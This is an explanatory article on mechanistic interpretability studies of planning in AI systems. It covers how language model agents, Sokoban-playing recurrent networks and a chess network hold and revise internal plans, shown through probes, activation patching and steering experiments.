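# How language model agents hold and revise internal plans over many steps

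## What an internal plan is and how it can outlast a single step

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. A language model agent is a program that uses such a network to act in an environment, such as a website or a simulated house. The network writes a response, the program carries out the action in that response, and the result comes back as more text for the network to read. Each round of this loop is a step, and a task can take dozens of steps.

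Tasks with many steps seem to require planning, since an early action often makes sense only because of a later one. Many agents write out a plan that anyone can read. Researchers have also looked for plans inside the network, in the numbers it computes while processing text, and have studied whether a plan formed there at one step still has any effect several steps later. Most of the evidence comes from small game-playing networks and open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download), because the methods need direct access to the network's internals.

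### The agent loop and a household example

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop the form that many later agents follow. At step $t$ the agent has a context, the text it can read, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. The model supplies a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which gives each possible next action a probability. *ReAct* added thoughts to the ordinary actions. A thought is text that changes nothing in the environment and is only added to the context, where later steps can use it. A trajectory is the full record of one run's thoughts, actions and observations, in order.

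*ALFWorld* (2020) introduced a household simulation of the same name that an agent plays through text. One of its standard tasks is to heat an object and put it somewhere. *SAPO* (2026), a paper on training such agents, includes a run in which a small model had to heat an apple and put it on a side table. In its first thought, the agent wrote that it needed to find an apple, heat it and then put it on the side table. Its first action was to go to the dining table. In a successful run, it would then pick up an apple, heat it in the microwave and take it to the side table.

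Suppose the agent reaches the microwave and finds a bowl inside, and the kitchen also has a stove. This complication is invented, and a prompt for ALFWorld agents in *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) even includes a remark that agents need not check whether an appliance is empty.

The goal in this example is a hot apple on the table. The written plan is the sentence in the first thought, which stays in the context until something removes it. The next action is the walk to the dining table. An internal plan is information in the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) about what the model will do later, and it has to help produce that later behaviour. This makes it harder to identify than the other three. While the agent heads for the dining table, its activations may already contain the information that the microwave comes afterwards, or they may contain nothing beyond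 the dining table. We can't tell which from the written plan, because an agent can write a plan that doesn't influence what it does, or follow one it never wrote down.

Persistence is the continued effect of a plan on the model's computation at later steps. Suppose an agent told to heat an apple is in the kitchen at step six, holding the cold apple. If it goes to the microwave, that is weak evidence of persistence, because the microwave is the obvious destination even without an earlier plan. Persistence can be detected only when the earlier plan has an effect that the current situation would not have produced by itself.

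An agent revises its plan when it replaces one planned course of action with another. For example, an agent that plans to heat an apple in the microwave might find a bowl inside. Going to the stove instead would be a revision, while taking the bowl out and then using the microwave would only fill a gap in the old plan. The two can be hard for an observer to tell apart for a step or so, because both start with an action that the agent's first thought didn't mention.

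### How a plan reaches a later step

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network assigns each token position a vector. A stack of layers then updates that vector. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the update is

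$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the hidden state, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $f_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward network that works on that position alone, and $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. Each layer adds to the vector and leaves the old content in the sum, so researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts on the next.

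Attention is the only way information moves between positions, and it moves only from earlier positions to later ones. At layer $l$, position $i$ receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of layer $l-1$ at positions up to and including $i$. Later tokens therefore can't change what the network has already computed at a position, so the software can store the parts that later positions will need, which are called cached activations.

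The simplest way for a plan to last is for the model to reread it. The first thought is still in the context at step six, and attention can pick up the words "heat it" there just as it can pick up a user's words. An agent's past actions can also preserve a plan this way. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied an agent that picks actions on web pages from a list, and disrupted the model's internal representation of that list with random noise. In about half of the steps with a valid choice, the agent had used the same page element earlier in the run, and in those steps it recovered the choice from its action history.

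The model can also attend to cached activations that hold more information than the words at those positions convey. During the first thought, the network may have computed that the microwave, not the stove, will do the heating. Later steps can then use that result without recomputing it. This is the same operation as rereading, since both are attention to an earlier position, but here the network derived the content while processing the text, which doesn't state it.

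The model may also carry no plan from one step to the next, and instead work the plan out again each time from the goal and the current situation. In the apple example in *SAPO*, the prompt for the second step restates the task and lists the recent observation and action, and the agent again writes that it first needs to find an apple and heat it. An agent that starts afresh at every step can appear to be sticking to one plan, as long as the same goal and a similar situation keep producing the same plan.

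Cached activations are computed from the text and are not a private memory that runs alongside it. The computation at a position depends only on the model's parameters and the tokens up to that position (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024, *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*). If the cache is deleted and the model processes the same text again, it produces the same activations, apart from rounding. The cache therefore can't hold a random choice between microwave and stove unless that choice has affected the text. If the agent's program removes an old thought from the context, the activations at its tokens are also removed, and the model has to reprocess everything after the gap. This matters for experiments that delete a written plan.

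Even when the text fully determines a quantity, that quantity may not appear in it. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this by training two-layer transformers on streams of random numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ At some positions the correct output was the current number, and at others it was the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. The output at position $n$ never depends on $\sin(10x_n)$, though later outputs might, yet the networks computed this value at position $n$ and stored it there.

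Wu and colleagues use "pre-caching" to mean that the network computes something now because it will be useful later. Their alternative explanation is "breadcrumbs", where the features that serve the present token happen to serve later ones too. To separate the two, they used "myopic" training, which stops errors at later positions from shaping the computation at earlier ones. Myopic training did badly on the number task. With 30% of positions requiring the sum, its normalised error was 1.03, compared with 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. In the small language model GPT-2, myopic training reduced performance only slightly, which favours breadcrumbs, but the effect grew with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B. Both models are tiny by present standards. Either mechanism could carry an internal plan, but pre-caching also implies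 that training shaped the early computation for the sake of the later one.

A recurrent network carries a state forward, $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, and updates it with every new input, so it can hold and revise a plan in that state without writing any text, as in the recurrent networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A transformer's cache, by contrast, only grows, so if the apple agent switches to the stove, attention can still read whatever its earlier positions encoded about the microwave, and the new plan has to outweigh it at the new positions. Attention at each layer also reads only the output of the layer below, so a result that first appears near the top of the stack is available to later tokens only near the top, unless the model writes it out.

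### Probes, patching and steering

A probe tests whether hidden states carry particular information. A researcher runs the model on many examples, saves the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and position, and trains a small model to predict some property from it. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where training sets $W$ and $b$, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. In the kitchen example, one could save the hidden state just before the first action of each run, label it with the appliance the agent eventually used, and train the probe to predict that label. The probe must then be tested on entirely new runs, because steps from the same run share most of their text.

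For a property with two values, the usual score is the AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. An AUC of 0.80 means that the probe orders four out of five such pairs correctly. The share of flagged cases that are actually positive may be higher or lower than 80%, because it also depends on the threshold and on how common positive cases are.

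A flexible probe can score well by memorising its training labels. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, such as a fixed random label for each word, and measure how much better it does on the real ones. Researchers can also test for a property that the probe cannot compute itself. In the experiment with random numbers, $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have a correlation below $10^{-20}$, so a linear probe that finds the sine in the hidden state must be reading something the network computed.

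Activation patching goes further and changes the computation. Rai and colleagues describe it as three runs. In the clean run, the model gets a prompt such as "heat the apple", and the agent goes to the microwave. In the corrupt run, it gets "cool the apple", and the agent goes to the fridge. In the patched run, the model gets the clean prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its counterpart from the corrupt run. If the agent now goes to the fridge, that activation affects the choice. Researchers use this version to look for components that are necessary for a behaviour. To look for components that are sufficient to restore some of the behaviour, they instead put a single clean activation into the corrupt run.

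The replacement has to be plausible. Zeros or random noise can put the network in a condition that never occurred in training, and a change in output may then show only that the network is broken. The location of the patch also matters. Overwriting the hidden state at the word "heat" would very likely send the agent to the fridge, but that would only confirm that the goal influences what the agent does.

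To steer a model, a researcher adds a vector $\alpha v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is a direction that seems to represent some property (often the weights of a probe) and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering needs no second prompt, but it may produce a hidden state that the model would never reach by itself. A natural comparison is to add a random direction of the same length.

### Three grades of evidence

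The weakest claim is that a plan can be decoded, meaning that a probe can recover information about later behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why this is not enough to show planning. If a model only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can correctly predict many of its future tokens even though the model does no planning. The kitchen example has the same problem. The prompt contains the word "heat", and heating nearly always means using the microwave, so a probe that predicts later microwave use may have detected only the goal.

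A better result is that the decoded information predicts behaviour beyond what position, task difficulty and visible text already predict. Position matters because late steps resemble one another (the agent is usually putting something down). Difficulty matters because hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. Visible text is the hardest of the three to beat. If a simple classifier can predict from the first thought which runs will end at the stove, a probe has to predict this more accurately. No probe can beat every possible text-based predictor, because the text determines the activations, and a strong enough predictor with access to the model's parameters could recompute them. The strength of the result therefore depends on the strength of the text baseline.

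The strongest grade is causal, meaning that changing the supposed plan changes the behaviour. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can decode a supposed plan that has little effect on the output. They had models complete rhyming couplets, and in the largest models of three families a probe at the line break could detect the coming rhyme. They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this moved the output to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though over only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect.

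Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition of planning, in which the representation must both cause the later word and shape the words that lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) includes a similar requirement in its formal test.

Suppose patching an agent's activations at step one changes where it goes at step six. If the patch also changed what the agent wrote at step one, the agent may have changed course because it reread the altered text. To show that the plan persisted in the activations, an experiment has to keep the text identical in the patched and unpatched runs and let only the activations differ.

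### Why agents are harder to study than single answers

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computation inside it. The position paper *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of agent failure. A surface-level failure is a slip in the output, such as a missing bracket in an otherwise correct command. In a trajectory-level failure, every command may be well formed, but the agent set out to do the wrong thing. In the paper's example, an agent told to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com searches Google instead and ends up on Wikipedia. The apple agent would fail in this way if it carried a cold apple to the table.

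They argue that such failures violate the assumptions behind the standard tools. The tools work best when a few components at a few positions produce the behaviour, whereas an agent's choice may draw on the whole history of the run. Patching needs two prompts that differ in one controlled respect, but once one apple agent has gone to the stove and another to the microwave, their observations and everything that follows differ too. The mistake may also have happened several steps before it shows. The outcome also depends partly on the environment, which can't be studied by analysing the model's activations.

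Their test case is the web agent already mentioned, which runs on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Over 300 runs on live websites, it produced 2,071 actions, 32.6% of which referred to page elements that were not on the list. When asked to find a Tesla on the site of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop". Aghzal and colleagues interpret this as the agent committing to a strategy that doesn't fit the site.

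A linear probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, distinguished invented actions from valid ones with an AUC of 0.80. Steering along a probe direction as the model began to name the page element corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. This evidence is causal but fragile, since the share corrected fell to 58% when the researchers changed the list's text format. Attempts to find the responsible parts of the network were less successful, and the best combination of attention and feed-forward adjustments fixed 8.9% of the invented actions.

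This is weaker evidence about plans over many steps than the framing suggests, because the probe and the steering both operate within a single step, somewhere between the end of the prompt and the action. In their position paper, Aghzal and colleagues say only that context from earlier steps may influence the commitment. The AUC of 0.80 could also partly reflect plain features of the page, such as how closely the list matches the task. Aghzal and colleagues acknowledge that one model on one kind of task is narrow evidence, and that some failures will fall between their two categories.

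Its point about comparison is better supported. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs of runs by deleting the valid action that the agent had chosen and running the step again. The agent then invented an element in 38% of cases and picked a different valid action in the other 62%. Either way, after one more step the two runs were on pages too different to compare.

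## Game-playing networks whose plans can be read and changed

Some of the clearest evidence of internal plans comes from small networks that play board games. In the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers can decode where a network will push its boxes dozens of moves later, and they can make it follow a different plan by writing that plan into its activations. The network produces no text, so it can only carry information from one step to the next in its activations.

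### Sokoban and a network trained to play it

A Sokoban player moves around a grid and must push every box onto a target square. The player pushes a box one square by walking into it and cannot pull it back. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player gets stuck. Most levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playing area. In its general form, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, making it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory.

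In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play the game by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and training makes the rewarding ones more likely. The training was model-free, meaning the designers supplied neither a simulator of the game nor a planning procedure. DRC still rivalled systems such as MuZero, which explicitly searches through possible futures, and it solved more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. These results suggested that DRC was planning, though a large set of good rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

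The network's design makes the question easier to settle, because researchers can look for what it has stored about a square in the numbers at that square's position. DRC has three recurrent layers. Each layer stores 32 board-sized grids of numbers, called channels, so every square has 32 numbers in each layer. At each step, or move, the network reads the board and runs through all three layers three times. Each run is called a tick. A layer updates a square's numbers by applying kernels, small sets of weights that combine the values at that square with those at its neighbours. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board. The stored numbers carry over to the next step.

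### Reading the plan square by square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict two properties of each square. The approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the push direction is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either can also be "never". The labels record what the agent did in the rest of the run.

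The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers stored at the square being classified and have 160 parameters. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. In the second layer, the probes for push direction reached an F1 of 0.91 to 0.93 across the four directions. The baseline scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

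A single square of the raw board contains little information about the future, so giving both probes a 3×3 patch is a fairer comparison. With the larger patch, the raw-board baseline's F1 rose to between 0.40 and 0.42, while the probe on the network's activations improved only slightly, to 0.93 or 0.94. The network evidently stores the information at the square itself. Approach direction was harder to decode, with an F1 of 0.80 to 0.84 from a single square in the last layer.

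This baseline shows that the network, not the probe, computed where the boxes would go, although a stronger program could compute this from the board.

The plan also extends many steps ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and tested similar probes on hard levels. They left out the first five steps of each run because the plan was still forming. Their probe for box moves predicted at least 90% of the moves 50 steps before they happened.

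### How a plan forms and changes

The push-direction probe's outputs, drawn as an arrow on each square, form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues followed these arrows through the first ticks and steps of levels they built by hand. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met. The network could extend several routes within one tick because its kernels work on the whole board at once, whereas standard planning programs extend one position at a time.

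Some early routes later disappeared. In one level, the first arrows showed a box going down a short corridor to a target. Pushing it there would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows showed a longer route around the corridor instead. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, but one box's route then changed to lead to a different target.

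The network also revised its plan when the board changed. In five examples, Bush and colleagues added a wall after the first step to block a planned route, and each time the network planned a new route to the target. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in three of the five examples they show and kept the longer route in the other two. They propose that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching there. These examples suggest that a blocked route triggers revision more reliably than a better alternative does, but five of each are too few to establish a rate.

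These revisions are easier to identify than the apple agent's because new arrows visibly replace the old ones before the agent has moved a box.

Plans improve if the network has more time before acting. Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 runs. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks. They also built levels in which an obvious first push would block a corridor with another box and target at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without any delay when the corridor had length 2, but needed to stand still for three steps to do so when it had length 14. During the delay, the decoded route grew backward from the far end, and the planned first push changed once the route reached the entrance.

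In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024, six extra steps of computation raised the success rate by 4.7%. The gain was larger on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network could solve only with the extra steps, it tended to push its first box onto a target too early when it didn't have them.

The researchers also noticed that the agent often walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. At the start of a circle, the decoded plan had an F1 of 51%, compared with 68% at matching points of other runs. It then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 in the other runs. A poor plan has more room to improve, so these figures alone don't show what the circles are for. But when the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing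 still, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels, so the circles mattered mainly because they provided computing time.

### Writing a different plan into the activations

To test whether the decoded plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They tried to steer the agent onto the long route by adding a probe's weights to the network's state, using the weights for "never" at the squares of the short route and those for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar length for comparison.

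| Layer edited | Agent's own path, probe vector | Agent's own path, random vector | Route of a box, probe vector | Route of a box, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied a lot from one vector to the next. Some of the agent's detours may therefore come from disturbing the network. A second set of 200 levels makes this explanation less likely for the main result. Without extra computing time, the agent solved none of these levels, because its first push blocked a corridor. When the researchers wrote in the push or the path the agent needed, it could solve levels it otherwise failed. A random disturbance is much less likely to produce a correct solution than to cause a detour.

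The experiment provides less evidence about whether plans persist, because the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step. It shows that the network acts on the plan in its state, but not that a plan written in once would have stayed there.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024 on about 24,000 positions from standard hard levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they moved the state only as far as they needed to push the probe's output up to a chosen value $\alpha$:

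$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

where $h$ is the state and $p$ the probe's weights for the desired direction. They also set the outputs for the other directions to zero. This changed the direction of a box as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have led to an obvious dead end. If an edit counted as successful when it could produce any one of the three alternative directions without such a dead end, the figure rose to 82.5%.

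The probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 of 72% on the same levels, but edits made with it worked in only 7.1% of cases.

When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that one instead. The network therefore keeps updating its plan from the board.

### The channels and kernels that extend a plan

A later paper explains much of this behaviour from the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and found that many could be read without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. They classed 59 channels as path channels, which hold the routes of boxes, the agent's path, or both. The other 37 mostly hold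 the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

Short-term path channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term path channels cover roughly 10 to 50 steps. Suppose two boxes have to cross the same square, the first going right and the second going down. The short-term channels handle the push right while a long-term channel stores the push down, so the network doesn't act on it too soon. Once the first box has moved, the push down transfers to a short-term channel.

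Taufeeque and colleagues also used the path channels to test directly whether the plan persists or the network works it out again at every step. They erased what the path channels had carried over and had the network recompute their values from the previous observation only. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly selected path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels changed doesn't fully explain the difference. The network depends on the plan it has already built, probably in part because it can't rebuild a long route within a single step.

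A plan begins when weights that respond to the picture of the board activate path channels around boxes and targets. Plan extension kernels then copy each activation to the next square in the same direction, with one set working forward from the boxes and another backward from the targets. Weaker kernels pass the activation to a channel for a different direction, which makes the route turn. Because these kernels are weaker, the network tends to continue straight and turn only where it can't. Negative values at squares with walls or targets stop the route from going further.

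Those negative values also make the network give up a route. In one 20×20 level, the search backward from the target went up to a wall, turned and ran into another wall. The negative value at the dead end spread back along the route through the same extension kernels, weakening it square by square until an alternative branch became stronger and reached the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network no longer abandoned the dead end, and its planned route went straight through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, the same edit kept the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening 85.1% of the time for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The lower figure may be because negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions.

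When two routes are usable, short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split, and the channel with the stronger activation stays active. Removing the connections between two competing directions left both routes active.

The network can choose a longer route over a shorter one. In one experiment, the researchers started it with two partial routes in its state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one. It normally picks short routes only because they usually reach the target first.

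The papers differ on whether the network really searches. Bush and colleagues describe its method as resembling parallel bidirectional search. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They had found neither several plans at once nor a value attached to each. Their 2025 analysis does show competing routes side by side, but the network chooses between them through something more like a race than a comparison of scores. For understanding how the network revises its plans, whether this counts as search matters less than the mechanism itself, which is now fairly well understood.

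The explanation also accounts for some failures. On a 40×40 version of the dead-end level, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares because training on small boards had made the kernels only strong enough for small boards. Strengthening the weights that update the state let the network solve the level, but strengthening them too much made its plans chaotic.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks they had trained from different random starting points. They still can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen route.

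### Look-ahead in a chess network

A network can compute future moves without recurrence. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine combines this network with an explicit search through possible games, but they removed the search and examined the network alone. The network reads a position once and gives every legal move a probability. It is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as one input token. They used a version that takes only the current board as input. This makes it simpler to construct altered boards for patching, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which studies the same network.

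They started from 900,000 chess puzzles with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded every puzzle that a weaker version of the network could solve, since simple rules might be enough to solve it, and every puzzle that the full network failed, which left 22,500. For each, they searched for a small change to the board, such as an extra piece, that greatly affected the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. Such a change is more likely to matter because of its later consequences than because of how the position looks.

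The researchers then patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original one, one square and layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the destination square of the third move (the player's next move after the winning move and the opponent's reply) reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect from any of 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

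A single attention head in layer 12 (each layer has several of these units) seems to carry much of this information to where the network uses it. The head often attends from the landing square of the first move to that of the third. Setting this one connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple probe that predicted the third move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network finds a single best line.

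The selection of puzzles limits the result to positions in which look-ahead was especially likely. It also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, from 47% to 83%. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%. Jenner and colleagues present their findings as proof that a network can learn look-ahead, but don't claim that it does so in every position.

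*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines cases where a network's final choice doesn't follow its look-ahead. It repeats the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but something else overrides it. The subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", suggests the second explanation. If that is right, finding a correct future move inside a network isn't enough to predict that the network will play towards it.

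The chess experiments study a single decision. The network receives each position as a separate input and carries nothing over from the last one, so it may compute the same continuation again after every move. The evidence that a network keeps a plan from one move to the next comes from Sokoban.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

In Sokoban-playing networks, probes can predict an agent's later behaviour. When researchers changed the decoded plan, the agent carried out a different one, and when they erased the stored plan, its performance collapsed. They have also traced how particular weights lead the network to extend or abandon a route. Two research groups found similar plans in separately trained networks. The evidence for plans in language models often comes from only a few prompts or one model, as with Ma and Rui's couplets.

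Much of this strength comes from the board, where each square corresponds to a fixed place in the network's state and a box can leave a square in only four directions. The researchers could therefore list nearly every possible piece of a plan in advance and label each one from the finished game. Nobody has such a list for an agent that books flights or repairs software. If a probe finds no plan in such an agent, the model may have none, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels or looked at the wrong tokens.

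A Sokoban agent also sees the whole board from the start, and the game's rules involve no chance. A plan made in the first few steps can therefore remain valid until the end, whereas a web agent often can't know what the next page contains. For the same reason, 50 moves in Sokoban are not directly comparable to the horizons measured in coding agents, where one step can include a long written response and a program's output.

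Because DRC is recurrent, it can weaken an abandoned route at every square along it, whereas a language model's old plan stays in its cache. The chess network also differs from a language model, even though it is a transformer, because every square can attend to every other. DRC can also improve its plan without moving, but a language model agent normally gets more computing time by producing more tokens, which it then reads as input.

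## Choosing a word before writing the words that lead to it

In ordinary text, plans can be studied at places where a later word limits the words before it. In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and also end in the right sound. A model that chooses the later word early and then writes towards it has the simplest kind of internal plan. A model could instead improvise, choosing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so the finished text doesn't show which one the model used.

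### A rhyme selected at the line break

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, completes a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's feed-forward layers using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at any token, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. The researchers could then trace which features had contributed to "rabbit". The tracing describes the imitation, not Haiku itself,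 and it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They used it to form hypotheses, which they tested by changing features in Haiku.

In the carrot couplet, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features at the line break, or injecting features for other words and rhymes, strongly changed the probability of the line's last word. In one test, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected "green" at one token at a time, and this had an effect only at the line break.

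The candidate word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let Haiku rewrite the whole line, it could produce "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison.

The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". That line doesn't rhyme, so the injection was strong enough to override the task. The 70% therefore measures how reliably the researchers could impose an ending. They found features for a planned word in about half of the poems, which is a better guide to how often Haiku picks an ending by itself. In the other half, Haiku may have improvised, or the transcoder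 may have had no feature for the word.

### Criteria for telling planning from improvisation

Because Haiku is a closed model, outside researchers can't repeat these experiments. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* sets out a test for open models, and applies it to Gemma-2-2B, a model from Google with about two billion parameters. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into interpretable parts much as a transcoder does. Each feature $f$ in layer $l$ has a direction $W_l[f]$ that it adds to the residual stream when active. Suppose the model is about to write the token $y_n$, and $y_m$ is a token it will write later. A feature at an earlier position $t$ counts as a plan for $y_m$ if it meets two conditions:

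- **Future-token encoding.** When the researchers convert $W_l[f]$ into scores for every token in the vocabulary, $y_m$ is among the highest.
- **Precursor influence.** When they subtract $\alpha W_l[f]$ from the residual stream at position $t$ and let the model continue, the next token $y_n$ changes, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes, and $y_m$ disappears from the output.

The test classifies a case as improvisation if a feature promotes $y_m$ but matters only immediately before the model writes $y_m$. It classifies a case as "can't say" if $y_m$ already appears in the prompt or if the subtraction turns the output into nonsense.

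In one worked example, the model must write Python code that sorts pairs of school subjects and marks by mark. It needs to call `sorted` with the extra argument `key=lambda x: x[1]`, where the `1` selects the second item of each pair. When the model is about to write the comma before `key`, a closing bracket would also be valid Python, but the code would then sort by subject.

The researchers first look for the features that produce the comma. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so 100 tokens of text give over 40 million combinations of feature and token position to test (the paper's figure of 4.2 million seems to be an error). They keep the smallest set that restores at least 60% of the model's prediction when everything else is set to zero, usually 20,000 to 30,000 combinations. Next, they check which of these promote a token that comes later. One feature, active at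 the word "sorted" three tokens before the comma, ranks "1" above every other token. When they subtract this feature, the model writes a closing bracket instead of the comma, ends the function, and never writes "1". Because the feature promotes "1" and removing it changes the comma, it counts under the test as a plan for a token eight places after the comma.

The feature is in the model's lowest layer, where information has passed between positions only once. It may represent something broader than the digit, such as the need to sort by a key. The test would still label the feature a plan for "1", because it can't distinguish a plan for one token from a feature that makes a whole construction likely.

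Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line rhymed, but no feature met both conditions. The researchers then examined the roughly 26,000 feature activations behind "habit". One group of features responded to sounds such as "et" and another to words of compulsion such as "must". Features promoting "habit" had an effect only at the last word. The researchers interpret this as sound and theme combining at the end of the line to produce the rhyme, without a plan.

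The test could have missed some kinds of plan. A model that had chosen a sound but not yet a word might have no feature that promotes "habit" early on, and a plan could lie in the part of the computation that the 60% threshold leaves out. But the same method found plans in code. Across 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve, the model planned some tokens and improvised others, sometimes switching between the two from one token to the next. The base version, without instruction tuning, also solved the improvised cases but did worse on the planned ones. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists, though the base version may have done worse only because the planned cases were harder.

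### How planning changes with model size

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They say a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word (forward planning) and a context that suits it (backward planning). When a model reads "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin". But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so they wouldn't count this as backward planning.

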